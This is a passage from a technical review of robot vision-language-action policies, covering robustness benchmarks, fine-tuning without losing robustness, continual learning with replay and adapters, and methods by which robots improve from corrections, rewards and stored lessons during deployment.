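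The high scores for reworded instructions are misleading, because OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. If each training scene always comes with the same instruction, a policy can reach a low training loss using the scene alone, which is the same kind of shortcut as recognising cows by the grass around them.

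Newer policies do much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a version of the ABot-M0 policy scored 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% across the 10,030 variations in LIBERO-Plus, without extra training on them. It scored 94.9% under new lighting, but only 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% with a new start pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model scored 87.8% overall, 2.1 points above π0.5. The *ΔWAM* model scored 96.2% with a new start pose, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a new layout.

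### Changes before and during a task

All the changes in these tests are in place before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes that occur while the robot is working, such as a moved target, a blocked path or a brief camera failure. It has 22 kinds of fixed change and 20 kinds that arise during the task. The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks.

The table shows average success rates in per cent for 14 of the policies. Cosmos Policy, FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change.

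| Policy | Unchanged | Fixed changes | Changes during the task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| UniVLA | 92.1 | 52.9 | 61.0 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |
| π0-FAST | 80.4 | 53.2 | 55.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| X-VLA | 95.0 | 61.2 | 66.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
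| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3 | 55.9 | 61.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 87.9 | 54.8 | 60.1 |

The other three were further versions of OpenVLA-OFT, and their success fell by similar amounts. Across all 17, fixed changes lowered success by 25.1 to 41.8 points, and changes during the task lowered it by 16.7 to 32.5 points (an average of 26.5 points).

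The two sets contain different changes, so the smaller drop does not mean that changes during a task are easier. Comparisons of the same kind of change gave mixed results. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target location for an object was changed before the task began, but only 29.2% when that location moved during the task. For camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when the change came before the task and 60.8% when it came during the task.

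Using new pictures more often did not reliably help. For five policies facing changes during the task, average success was 21.6% when the robot carried out each whole chunk of actions before using new pictures, 24.1% when it carried out half a chunk, and 19.2% when it carried out an eighth. Frequent updates let a robot react sooner, but carrying out less of each chunk gives less protection against compounding error.

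Combined changes were much harder than single ones. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with one fixed change and 92.5% with another. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed about 65% of the time with both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. The other four policies in this test scored between 9.2% and 12.9%. A policy that always succeeded at one of the eight tasks and failed at the rest would score 12.5%, so these similar scores could also mean that the combination makes most of the tasks nearly impossible.

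The benchmark paper reports the same reaching for absent objects, but gives a more cautious explanation of these failures than Zhou and colleagues do. It states that such behaviour does not by itself prove memorisation.

### Training on varied conditions

Domain randomisation is a common way to deal with differences between simulation and reality. In each practice run, the developer randomly changes simulator settings such as friction, lighting, textures and camera position. If the settings vary widely enough, the real world may resemble another variation. The method assumes that the developer has varied the right settings widely enough. If the friction coefficient ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 in training, the policy may not handle an oily surface with a coefficient of 0.1.

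LIBERO-Pro2.0 includes a related test, though only in simulation. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on eight tasks with five kinds of change, using ten demonstrations per task, and tested it on other tasks with the same kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two thirds of the gain came from blocked paths, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With changed cameras, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

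Training a model on one set of variations may also do little to prepare it for another. OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on data from LIBERO-Plus averaged 59.2% under LIBERO-Pro2.0's fixed changes, compared with 58.9% for the standard version.

### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Like image classifiers, robot policies can become less robust when developers fine-tune them on a narrow set of examples. Yadav and colleagues taught a real robot arm to wipe a whiteboard, using about 50 demonstrations, and to put plates in a rack, using about 100. Each set of demonstrations was recorded in a single place. Policies trained with ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded 70–80% of the time in that place, but only 30–50% of the time with new objects, backgrounds or camera angles.

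Their remedy, RETAIN, averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned policies, as WiSE-FT does for image classifiers. Under the new conditions, the averaged policy succeeded more than 60% of the time with the plates and nearly 80% with the whiteboard. It also did as well as the original policy on 44 other tasks. The researchers chose the mixing weight in one unfamiliar scene and tested it in two others. RETAIN worked better when the original policy had trained on more robot data.

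Grover, Kolobov and Shah (2026), in *RAFT*, prepare the policy before it learns the new movements:

1. An image-and-text model labels the demonstrations with information such as the outlines of important objects and the path of the gripper.
2. The policy learns to predict these labels, while only small LoRA adapters change.
3. The developer freezes the adapters and fine-tunes much of the remaining network on the demonstrated movements.

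Keeping these steps separate improved RAFT's success rate. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, RAFT succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its rate fell to 74% when the adapters kept changing in the last step, and to 63% when the policy learned labels and movements together.

The gains were much larger on real robots. With one arm and 50 demonstrations, RAFT succeeded in 75% of trials with new object colours, extra objects or a different tabletop, compared with 28% for ordinary fine-tuning. The two were close in familiar conditions, at 63% and 60%. When a two-armed robot had to open a box and put an object inside, RAFT succeeded 70% of the time and ordinary fine-tuning 35%, but these figures combine familiar and changed conditions.

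RETAIN scored 29% on the box task, lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Its developers had found an advantage in tests with a different robot, pretrained policy and set of tasks, so that advantage does not carry over to every setting.

### Which part of the model has to change

A developer who knows the kind of shift may not need to retrain the whole policy. Syed and colleagues fine-tuned one part of a model at a time on data from the new conditions and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size:

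ρ = ‖new weights − old weights‖ / ‖old weights‖.

In tests of five vision-language-action models with 93 million to 7 billion parameters, the weights changed most in the image encoder when visual appearance changed and in the language model when instructions were reworded. New objects mainly affected the image encoder and the part that produces actions, probably because an object with a new shape also needs a new grip. The pattern was the same on two benchmarks. A change in one part's weights does not prove that the part caused the failure, since a large part of the network can also compensate for errors elsewhere.

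The researchers then estimated these differences from ten unlabelled observations and gave larger LoRA adapters to the parts that seemed to need them. On a real robot arm with reworded instructions, the policy succeeded in 5 of 30 trials without adaptation, 21 with the targeted adapters, and 7 with adapters of about the same total size spread evenly. Full fine-tuning trained about 2,500 times as many weights as the targeted adapters and succeeded in 22. When clutter partly hid the target, no single part stood out and targeting gave no clear advantage.

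In RETAIN's simulations, Yadav and colleagues found that averaging only the language model's weights worked about as well as averaging all of them, even when the changes were visual. This need not conflict with Syed and colleagues' results. Syed and colleagues measured what a policy must change to learn new conditions, while Yadav and colleagues looked for the part that fine-tuning had damaged, which may be different.

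### Stopping before a failure

A robot can also pause when conditions change. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, pausing after a change raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four of five policies but lowered it by 15.7 points for the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT. The experimenters knew when each change occurred, but a robot in use would have to detect it.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to predict failures from a VLA's internal activity. The monitor has stated limits on how often it will miss a failure or raise a false alarm. On unfamiliar tasks, these limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for earlier monitors.

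## Teaching robots new skills one after another

Two studies from 2026 measured how much VLAs forget as they learn new skills. Both found that sequential fine-tuning erases old skills and that experience replay, which mixes stored examples into the new training, can preserve them. Their conclusions still sound opposed, because *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, March) reported very little forgetting in simulation, while *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, May) reported severe forgetting on real robots.

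### Replay in simulation

Liu, Kim and colleagues trained two VLAs and several small policies on four sets of ten tasks from the LIBERO simulator. The VLAs, π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, have three billion parameters each. The small policies had no robot pretraining and included a transformer with about 15 million parameters. All the models learned by imitating demonstrations. After each task, the researchers stored 1,000 randomly chosen steps, about 20% of the task's data. Half the training examples for each later task came from these stored steps.

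They measured forgetting as negative backward transfer (NBT). NBT has the opposite sign from backward transfer, so positive values mean forgetting, and it averages the drop in success rate over every later test instead of using only the last one. Suppose a robot learns three tasks. Its success rate on task one falls from 90% to 70% after task two and to 60% after task three, an average drop of 25 points. Its success on task two falls from 88% to 80% after task three, a drop of 8 points. Task three has no later test and counts as zero, so NBT is (25 + 8 + 0) / 3 = 11 points, or 0.11. Backward transfer for the same robot is (−30 − 8) / 2 = −19 points.

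The table shows NBT averaged over the four sets of tasks.

| Old data kept | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small transformer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | −0.016 | 0.027 | 0.245 |
| 2% | 0.145 | 0.269 | 0.443 |
| 0.2% | 0.570 | 0.752 | 0.617 |

With 20% replay, the pretrained models forgot almost nothing, and 2% still prevented much of the forgetting. With 0.2%, or ten steps per task, all three models forgot most of what they had learned. GR00T has the highest value in that row because it had the highest success rate right after learning a task, about 92%, compared with 64% for the small transformer.

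Without replay, the pretrained models also forgot heavily. On the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, in which the robot puts a different item in a basket each time, NBT was 0.696 for π0 and 0.752 for GR00T. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, barely helped, with an NBT of 0.608 for π0 and 0.766 for GR00T.

### Skills that return after brief retraining

Some language models keep skills that they seem to have lost. To test whether π0 does too, Liu, Kim and colleagues trained it on one more task with only 0.2% replay, then retrained it on the old task with all of that task's original data. π0 regained its best success rate in 6–11% of the steps it had first needed. The small transformer needed 33–187%, and on most sets of tasks it relearned more slowly than it had first learned.

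The researchers also combined parts of the model from before and after it learned the new task. Performance on the old task suffered more when they paired the newer image-and-language part with the older action part than when they did the reverse. More of the damage was therefore in how the model processed the scene and instruction than in how it produced movements.

This repair requires the old demonstrations. The test also measured the loss after only one new task, so it does not show how much would remain after a long series of tasks.

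### What pretraining contributes

Liu, Kim and colleagues name pretraining as a main reason for the low forgetting. They compared three versions of π0 with 20% replay on three of the four sets of tasks. Success appears to have been measured right after the model learned each task, because models that later forgot almost everything still have high values.

| Model | Success (%) | NBT |
|---|---:|---:|
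| π0, pretrained on images, text and robot data | 86.3 | −0.032 |
| π0, pretrained on images and text only | 89.9 | 0.016 |
| π0, trained from scratch | 65.5 | −0.039 |
| Small transformer | 67.8 | 0.191 |

The version trained from scratch forgot as little as the pretrained ones, so pretraining cannot explain the low forgetting at this level of replay. Pretraining did help the model learn the tasks. Model size may explain more of the difference from the small transformer. Among versions of π0 trained from scratch, NBT fell from 0.110 for the smallest to −0.052 for the largest.

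Pretraining helps more when less old data is available. As the researchers shrank the buffer, the gap in forgetting between the pretrained versions and the one trained from scratch widened.

### Ten tasks on real robots

Zhu and colleagues collected 4,000 demonstrations of ten tasks on a pair of robot arms. Five tasks needed one arm, such as hanging a cup or folding a towel, and five needed both, such as folding a T-shirt. They fine-tuned all the weights of π0.5. Their scores are not success rates, because they gave partial credit for each completed step. For example, a robot that carried the cup to the rack but failed to hang it would score 50 out of 100.

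The table shows average scores after training on all five tasks of each kind, with backward transfer (BWT) in points.

| Training | One arm, score | One arm, BWT | Two arms, score | Two arms, BWT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate model for each task | 86.9 | – | 88.0 | – |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| Sequential with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |

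Replay did better than training on all the tasks jointly, although both used 24,000 training steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the tasks' gradients when the model learns everything at once. But most of the gap on the single-arm tasks comes from pressing a button, on which joint training scored 33.3 and replay 100. On the other four, joint training averaged 94.9 and replay 96.5. Replay's advantage was more consistent on the two-arm tasks. The experiments used a single random seed, so they do not establish that learning tasks in sequence is generally better.

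### How much to store and how often to replay it

The real robots needed surprisingly little data from earlier tasks. Backward transfer on the single-arm tasks was +1.5 with a 20% buffer, +0.25 with 2%, and −8.95 with 0.2%.

These percentages are calculated differently from those in the simulation study. Zhu and colleagues set the buffer's total size as a percentage of one task's demonstrations and divided it among all the old tasks. With 500 demonstrations per task, a 2% buffer held ten demonstrations, enough for two from each of four old tasks. Liu, Kim and colleagues kept the full percentage for every old task, but stored individual steps instead of whole demonstrations. Their smallest buffer held ten steps per task, while the smallest buffer on the real robots held at least one complete demonstration. This probably explains much of the difference in forgetting at 0.2%.

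Replay frequency had a larger effect. When 5% of training batches came from the buffer, backward transfer was −21.1. It rose to −8.75 at 10%, +1.5 at 20% and +8.68 at 50%. At 50%, however, the robot learned new tasks less well, and its low initial scores may have left more room for later improvement. Zhu and colleagues chose 20%.

That setting failed when the researchers alternated single-arm and two-arm tasks in one series of ten. Single-arm tasks taught the model to keep the other arm still, which damaged its two-arm skills. The researchers raised the replay frequency to 30% and sampled two-arm examples twice as often as single-arm ones. With these changes, average backward transfer was −2.7.

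### Keeping the scale of movements fixed

A robot policy usually predicts movements on a standard scale, and software converts its outputs into physical commands. This step is called action normalisation. For each joint, the developer finds the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in a dataset, q₁ and q₉₉, and converts a movement a into

2 × (a − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁) − 1.

The two percentiles become −1 and +1, so if they change between tasks, the same output represents a different movement. Suppose a joint moves between −10 and 10 degrees per step in task one, but only between −2 and 2 in task two. A movement of 1 degree is 0.1 on task one's scale and 0.5 on task two's. If the model learns to output 0.5 in task two and the software converts it using task one's scale, the joint moves 5 degrees instead of 1.

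Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the scale for each task. Keeping the first task's scale throughout worked best. Giving each task its own scale disrupted transfer between tasks, as did training with separate scales and then testing with the first task's scale.

The first task's scale can still be a poor choice if later tasks need larger movements. In a September follow-up, *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set the scale before any task began and kept it fixed. They based it on eight demonstrations covering the kinds of movement the robot was likely to need, such as reaching, pushing and rotating, without using the later tasks or their objects. This method performed best on all four series of real-robot tasks, ahead of the three earlier approaches and one that recalculated the scale after each task. A range that is too wide also causes problems, because fine movements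 then become very small differences on the standard scale.

### Were the simulated tests too easy?

Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier simulated tests underestimated forgetting. They object that researchers calculated the action scale from the whole series of tasks before training, which gave the model information about future tasks. They also object that pretraining data often includes the benchmark's tasks, so a model may appear to retain a new skill that it already had.

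The flaw raised in the first objection is real, because a robot in use cannot know the range of its future tasks. But it cannot be the main reason replay worked in simulation, since replay also worked on the real robots with a scale taken from the first task alone. Overlap with pretraining does not fully explain the results either, because the version of π0 pretrained only on images and text, without robot data, still forgot almost nothing with 20% replay.

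### Reinforcement learning without old data

Reinforcement learning can preserve robot skills without replay. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), Hu, Shim and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter VLA, on five simulated tasks one after another. The model practised each task and received a reward only when it succeeded. The researchers used GRPO, which compares the rewards of several attempts, and trained only LoRA adapters, which they did not reset between tasks.

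The table shows average success after the last task, in per cent, and forgetting, in percentage points. Hu and colleagues also call their measure NBT, but it uses only the final test, so it is backward transfer with the opposite sign.

| Method | Spatial, success | Spatial, NBT | Object, success | Object, NBT | Long tasks, success | Long tasks, NBT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 56.9 | – | 55.6 | – | 83.0 | – |
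| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 | 0.3 | 93.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 | −2.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 66.1 | 0.7 | 82.6 | 0.1 | 86.6 | 0.8 |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2 | 0.6 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 88.8 | −0.2 |
| All tasks together | 85.8 | – | 95.7 | – | 90.5 | – |

Plain sequential training did as well as or better than the methods designed to prevent forgetting. It also raised success on related tasks outside the training series, and forgetting stayed low in a series of 30 tasks.

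The result depended on reinforcement learning, the size of the policy and the use of adapters. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, NBT rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points. This fits the earlier finding that on-policy training keeps a model closer to its original behaviour. With a policy of only 12 million parameters, the final success rate fell to 13.1%. Training all the weights instead of adapters gave a final success rate of 7.3%, far below the starting level.

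The last comparison may exaggerate the importance of LoRA. Full training used the same learning rate as the adapters and changed the weights about ten times as much, so the rate may have been too high for full training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, trained all the weights of a different VLA at a rate 20 times lower, and forgetting stayed low.

The method needs no practice by the robot. For each recorded scene, the model proposes several short sequences of movements, and each sequence earns more reward the closer it is to the demonstration. Training also replays five demonstrations from each old task. In simulation, negative backward transfer (NBT), a measure of forgetting, was 1.5 to 12.8 points, compared with 6.8 to 25.2 for supervised fine-tuning with the same replay. On four real-robot tasks, NBT fell from 18.3 to 6.1, and success on newly learned tasks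 rose from 56.3% to 80.0%.

Hu and colleagues' experiments were easier in one respect, because they chose tasks at which the model already succeeded some of the time, so training mostly improved existing skills. All their tests were in simulation, and Zhu and colleagues' objection about future data applies to them too. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting in related image-and-text models trained with reinforcement learning on a series of reasoning tasks.

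### Adding adapters when old data is gone

A developer who has only new demonstrations and no safe way for the robot to practise can add weights, called adapters, for each task. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing where to add adapters and which to use. It relies on autoencoders, small networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input but reconstruct unfamiliar input poorly.

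1. For a new task, run the model on the demonstrations and measure how well each layer's existing autoencoders reconstruct the layer's input.
2. If a layer's input is unfamiliar to all of them, add a new adapter there. Otherwise reuse the adapter linked to the closest match. If no layer needs a new adapter, add one to the earliest layer anyway.
3. Train only the new adapters, and then train a new autoencoder for each of these layers.
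4. When the robot is working, use the adapter in each layer whose autoencoder has the lowest error.

To judge whether an input is familiar, the method compares the autoencoder's error on it with the usual error. If the usual error is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an error of 1.6 on a new task is three standard deviations higher. With a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations, the input counts as unfamiliar.

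Römer and colleagues tested a policy with about 200 million parameters on three sets of ten LIBERO tasks. With their method, forgetting was 0.3 to 1.9 points, compared with 21 to 25 for replay and 75 to 95 for sequential fine-tuning. Forgetting was also high, at 72 to 91 points, with ordinary LoRA adapters merged into the model after each task. Their method was slightly worse than replay at learning new tasks, with success 1.6 to 4.7 points lower.

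After robots had learned five real-world tasks in sequence, average success was 64% with CLARE and 40% with replay, based on ten trials per task. The model grew by about 2% per task, so 50 tasks would roughly double its size. In simulation, raising the threshold for adding adapters cut their number from 60 to 16 with only a slight loss of performance.

### What explains the different results

The studies agree most clearly that supervised fine-tuning without protection against forgetting causes large losses. These ranged from 56 to 95 points in the experiments by Liu, Kim and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Römer and colleagues. In *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026), the average loss over ten LIBERO tasks was 76.8 points. These figures come from both simulated and real robots, so the March and May studies differ mainly in whether training used replay.

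Results for replay vary much more. With replay, Römer and colleagues' policy still had 21 to 25 points of forgetting, while π0, which is 15 times larger, had almost none. Model size may explain the difference, but it is not enough on its own. *PHASER* (2026) shows a seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA that passed only 20 of 55 checks on learned tasks when the stored examples were chosen at random, and all 55 when they covered each phase of a movement. Random selection can miss brief but important moments, such as when the gripper first touches an object. These counts come from selected video demonstrations with one attempt per check, so they are only a rough measure of the problem.

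A robot trained with only a small buffer of old demonstrations can also forget which goal an instruction refers to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Expert Replay* that an old instruction could make a robot pursue a goal it had learned later. They reduced forgetting by also preserving the model's responses to old instructions, without storing more demonstrations.

A robot that keeps its old skills under familiar conditions can still lose them under new ones. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the π0 experiment with 20% replay and again found almost no forgetting in the original scenes, with NBT between −0.036 and 0.026. They then tested the same tasks with changes such as a moved camera, different lighting or reworded instructions. Average NBT was 0.40 to 0.48 on three sets of tasks and 0.16 on the hardest set, where success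 was lower to begin with and so had less room to fall. Success under these changes often fell to almost zero after the model learned one or two more tasks.

The stored examples came only from the original scenes, so replay did not train the model to preserve its performance elsewhere. The model's internal features still contained some of the necessary information in the changed scenes. A linear model trained on those features could partly recover the positions of the gripper and the object, but one trained on features from the original scenes usually could not.

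## Robots that improve while deployed

A robot at work produces data that prepared demonstrations lack: its own mistakes, people's corrections and the outcome of each attempt. Developers can use this data to retrain the robot's policy. Some other methods adapt a model during a task and then restore its original weights, while others keep the weights fixed and store lessons as text.

### Learning from corrections

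Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy for compounding errors called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have an expert give the right action for each of these situations.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier data, retrain the policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

If the gripper stops a centimetre too far to the left, the next dataset includes that position and the movement that corrects it. The original demonstrations stay in the collection, so DAgger also replays old data. The expert can share control while the policy is still weak. As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes it, the policy that runs in each round is

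β × expert + (1 − β) × robot,

so with β = 0.5 the expert chooses about half the actions.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games. A human expert supplied the steering for a racing game, and a planning program supplied the moves for Super Mario Bros. People find it hard to specify a robot's correct joint movements from a recorded picture, so developers often use a version in which an operator watches the robot and takes over when it makes a mistake.

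A correction made in one situation may not help in another, so in *OopsieRecover* (2026) the operator describes the intended behaviour as well as demonstrating it. An image-and-text model then proposes a general rule, such as a penalty for tilting a mug that applies only while the robot is putting it down. Task progress on real robots was 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, and the corrections also worked with new objects and scenes.

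### Learning from successes and failures

Most of what a robot does at work has no human correction attached. Copying all of it would teach the robot to repeat its mistakes, as Physical Intelligence points out. The company's method, RECAP, uses the outcome of each attempt to separate good actions from bad ones. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the steps:

1. Run the policy. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and may take over to correct mistakes.
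2. Train a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. Failed attempts receive a large penalty.
3. Use these predictions to calculate each action's advantage, which is the number of steps it saved or cost.
4. Label actions "positive" if their advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive.
5. Train the policy on all the data, with the label as part of its text input. When the robot works, set the label to "positive".

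Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain. If it predicts 30 after the robot takes 50 steps, the robot has saved 20 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the robot drops a cup during those 50 steps and the prediction is 90 instead, the advantage is −40. The policy still trains on the dropped cup, but as an example of behaviour with a negative advantage.

Compared with a version of the model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut the failure rate by about half. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

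The robots sometimes improved without corrections. In one test, they folded T-shirts and shorts without human help, making 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and completed 50% more items per hour afterward. In another, two rounds of 600 attempts taught a policy to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues found corrections most useful for large mistakes. Even experts' corrections vary in quality, and taking over does little to make the robot faster.

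Each round of RECAP starts from the pretrained model instead of the previous round's weights, because this prevented the policy from drifting. The robot's experience carries over between rounds only through the dataset, so the method is closer to periodic retraining than to continuous learning.

### Practising only the difficult steps

Retraining a whole VLA is slow, and many tasks fail because of one or two steps. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of a robot that may easily pick up a screwdriver but struggle to align it with a tiny screw. The company's next method, described in *RL Token* (2026), trains the VLA to compress the information relevant to a task into a single internal representation. Only two small networks then learn from practice. One uses this representation to adjust the VLA's proposed movements, and the other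 estimates how well the adjustments will work.

*Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) tested RL Token on three precision tasks. RL Token succeeded in 74 of 90 trials, including 29 of the 30 that involved inserting a screw. The paper's own method, which trains one layer of the VLA, did better, especially at using scissors and opening a box.

*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate correction for each difficult step. Suppose a task has three steps, which a robot completes 95%, 95% and 40% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the robot completes the whole task 36% of the time. Making both easy steps perfect raises this only to 40%, while improving the hard step to 80% doubles it to 72%.

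The PARTS method keeps the main policy fixed. People identify the difficult steps, and coding agents write programs that determine when a correction applies, whether an attempt succeeded and how to prepare the next one. A small network then learns to adjust, within set limits, a few aspects of the movement, such as how far the gripper closes. Each attempt at the step receives its own reward, so the robot can learn from a good grasp even if a later step fails.

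- **Plugging in a cable:** success on the whole task rose from 50% to 95% after 29 minutes of practice.
- **Sorting LEGO bricks:** the share of bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82% after 17 minutes.
- **Putting earbuds in their case:** success quadrupled. The paper's combined figures for the two-armed robot imply a rise from 10% to 40%.

Each result comes from 20 trials, so the 95% success rate on the cable task means 19 successes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%.

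With the same amount of practice, RL Token improved little on the starting policy on average, although Su and colleagues had to rebuild RL Token from its description. EXPO-FT, which updated the main policy using rewards for the whole task, did worse than the starting policy and sometimes damaged skills that had been reliable, such as unplugging the cable. Reinforcement learning often forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but this result suggests it can still damage old skills when successes are rare and practice is short.

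### A memory that learns during a task

Most robot policies choose their movements from the current picture or a few recent ones. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA and its university partners, give a vision-language-action model (VLA) a longer memory by adding test-time training layers, whose weights change during use. They trained the model on sequences of up to 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes. The time it needs to choose a movement does not grow with the length of the history.

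RoboTTT averaged 79% on three assembly tasks, compared with 42% for the same kind of VLA without a memory and 56% for one with a different memory design. It fully completed a ten-stage task lasting about five minutes in 2 of 10 trials, and the other two never completed it. Adding an earlier image to the input of the VLA without a memory lowered its score on a toy-car task from 57% to 39.5%, possibly because the policy learned misleading patterns from its own past movements.

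Jiang and colleagues also changed how the model learns from corrections. Standard DAgger training uses the operator's movements and discards the robot's mistakes. Their version uses both to update the memory but trains the model to imitate only the operator, so the model can learn which correction follows which mistake. With 100 corrected attempts, this raised RoboTTT's score by a relative 36%. Standard DAgger raised the scores of the two models with a memory by an average of 13%.

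RoboTTT's memory resets before each attempt, so it can recover from a missed screw within an attempt but retains no information about the miss in the next one.

### Keeping lessons as text

A robot can keep lessons between attempts without changing any weights if its controller can read them. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to control a two-armed robot. Their system, LEXP, works in a loop:

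1. A planner divides the task into steps and suggests a method for the current one.
2. GPT-6 Astra chooses a movement, and software checks it before the robot carries it out.
3. An experience module compares the result with the plan and records useful lessons, including when they apply and what evidence supports them.
4. The module uses relevant lessons to write feedback for the next decision.

Across 12 tasks with three trials each, the model succeeded in 2 of 36 trials with no memory of earlier actions, 19 with an ordinary record of them, and 23 with LEXP. Most of the gain therefore came from the ordinary record, and the difference between 19 and 23 could be due to chance.

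A test of three tasks gives more direct evidence that the stored lessons help. The full system succeeded in seven of nine trials, but without stored lessons it succeeded in only three. In one task, the robot had to move bread with tongs. On its first attempt, it turned the tongs so that a camera could see their tips after 333 seconds. On the next two attempts, it started a similar inspection after 88 and 83 seconds, this time by moving the camera on its free wrist.

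Memory helped some models but not others. On three tasks with small objects, a record of earlier actions raised GPT-6 Astra's successes in nine trials from 0 to 8 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 0 to 4, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 1 to 0.

This approach still fails at some skills. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model's code for grasping a toy with a robotic hand failed even after the model had summarised its failures and received a hint, whereas scripts written by people worked every time. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a simulated walking robot became steadier over five attempts at an obstacle course but never reached the end.

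### A world model that corrects itself

A world model predicts what will happen after an action, and a planner uses those predictions to choose actions that reach a goal. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that is corrected during planning. After each short sequence of actions, the system compares the predicted scene with the real one, takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the error, and plans again. The real outcome serves as the training target, so no one has to label the data. Each update adds only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds.

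All the tests were in simulation. The updates nearly doubled the success rate at pushing objects with unfamiliar shapes. In unfamiliar mazes, they raised it from 53% to 66% with one of the two planners, and to 79% when they changed an earlier layer of the model.

AdaJEPA restores its original weights at the start of each episode (one attempt at a task). In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether it should keep its updated weights instead. They found that AdaJEPA mainly corrects an error shared by all the actions it considers. For example, if the model predicts that every push will leave a block two centimetres farther right than it does, the planner will stop with the block two centimetres left of the goal. Correcting only this shared error gave 91% of AdaJEPA's improvement.

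The table shows success rates in per cent for a familiar shape and an unfamiliar one.

| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---:|---:|
| No updates | 48.7 | 24.7 |
| AdaJEPA | 78.0 | 52.0 |
| Common correction, updated during the episode | 72.0 | 40.7 |
| Common correction from the previous episode | 45.3 | 16.0 |
| Adapter trained on 100 earlier episodes | 76.0 | 55.3 |
| Adapter plus temporary updates | 86.7 | 77.3 |

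Reusing a correction from the previous episode was worse than making no correction, because much of the error was specific to that episode. But an adapter trained on many episodes learned which errors kept recurring. The best system combined quick updates, which it discarded after each episode, with a slowly trained adapter, which it kept.

### Practical limits

Robots have far fewer attempts to learn from than language models, which can try thousands of problems in parallel. When Amin and colleagues taught robots to assemble boxes, each round took 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or up to 160 hours of robot time. Failures also wear out the equipment.

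Someone usually has to reset the scene after each attempt. In PARTS, the robot could put a LEGO brick back on the table, but it couldn't pull an earbud out of its case. The practice times of 17 and 29 minutes exclude resets and pauses for training, so the sessions took longer.

A robot that tries new movements can damage objects or hurt people. RL Token and PARTS reduce this risk by keeping movements close to those of the original policy, but this limits what the robot can discover, and even a small change in movement can be dangerous near a person.

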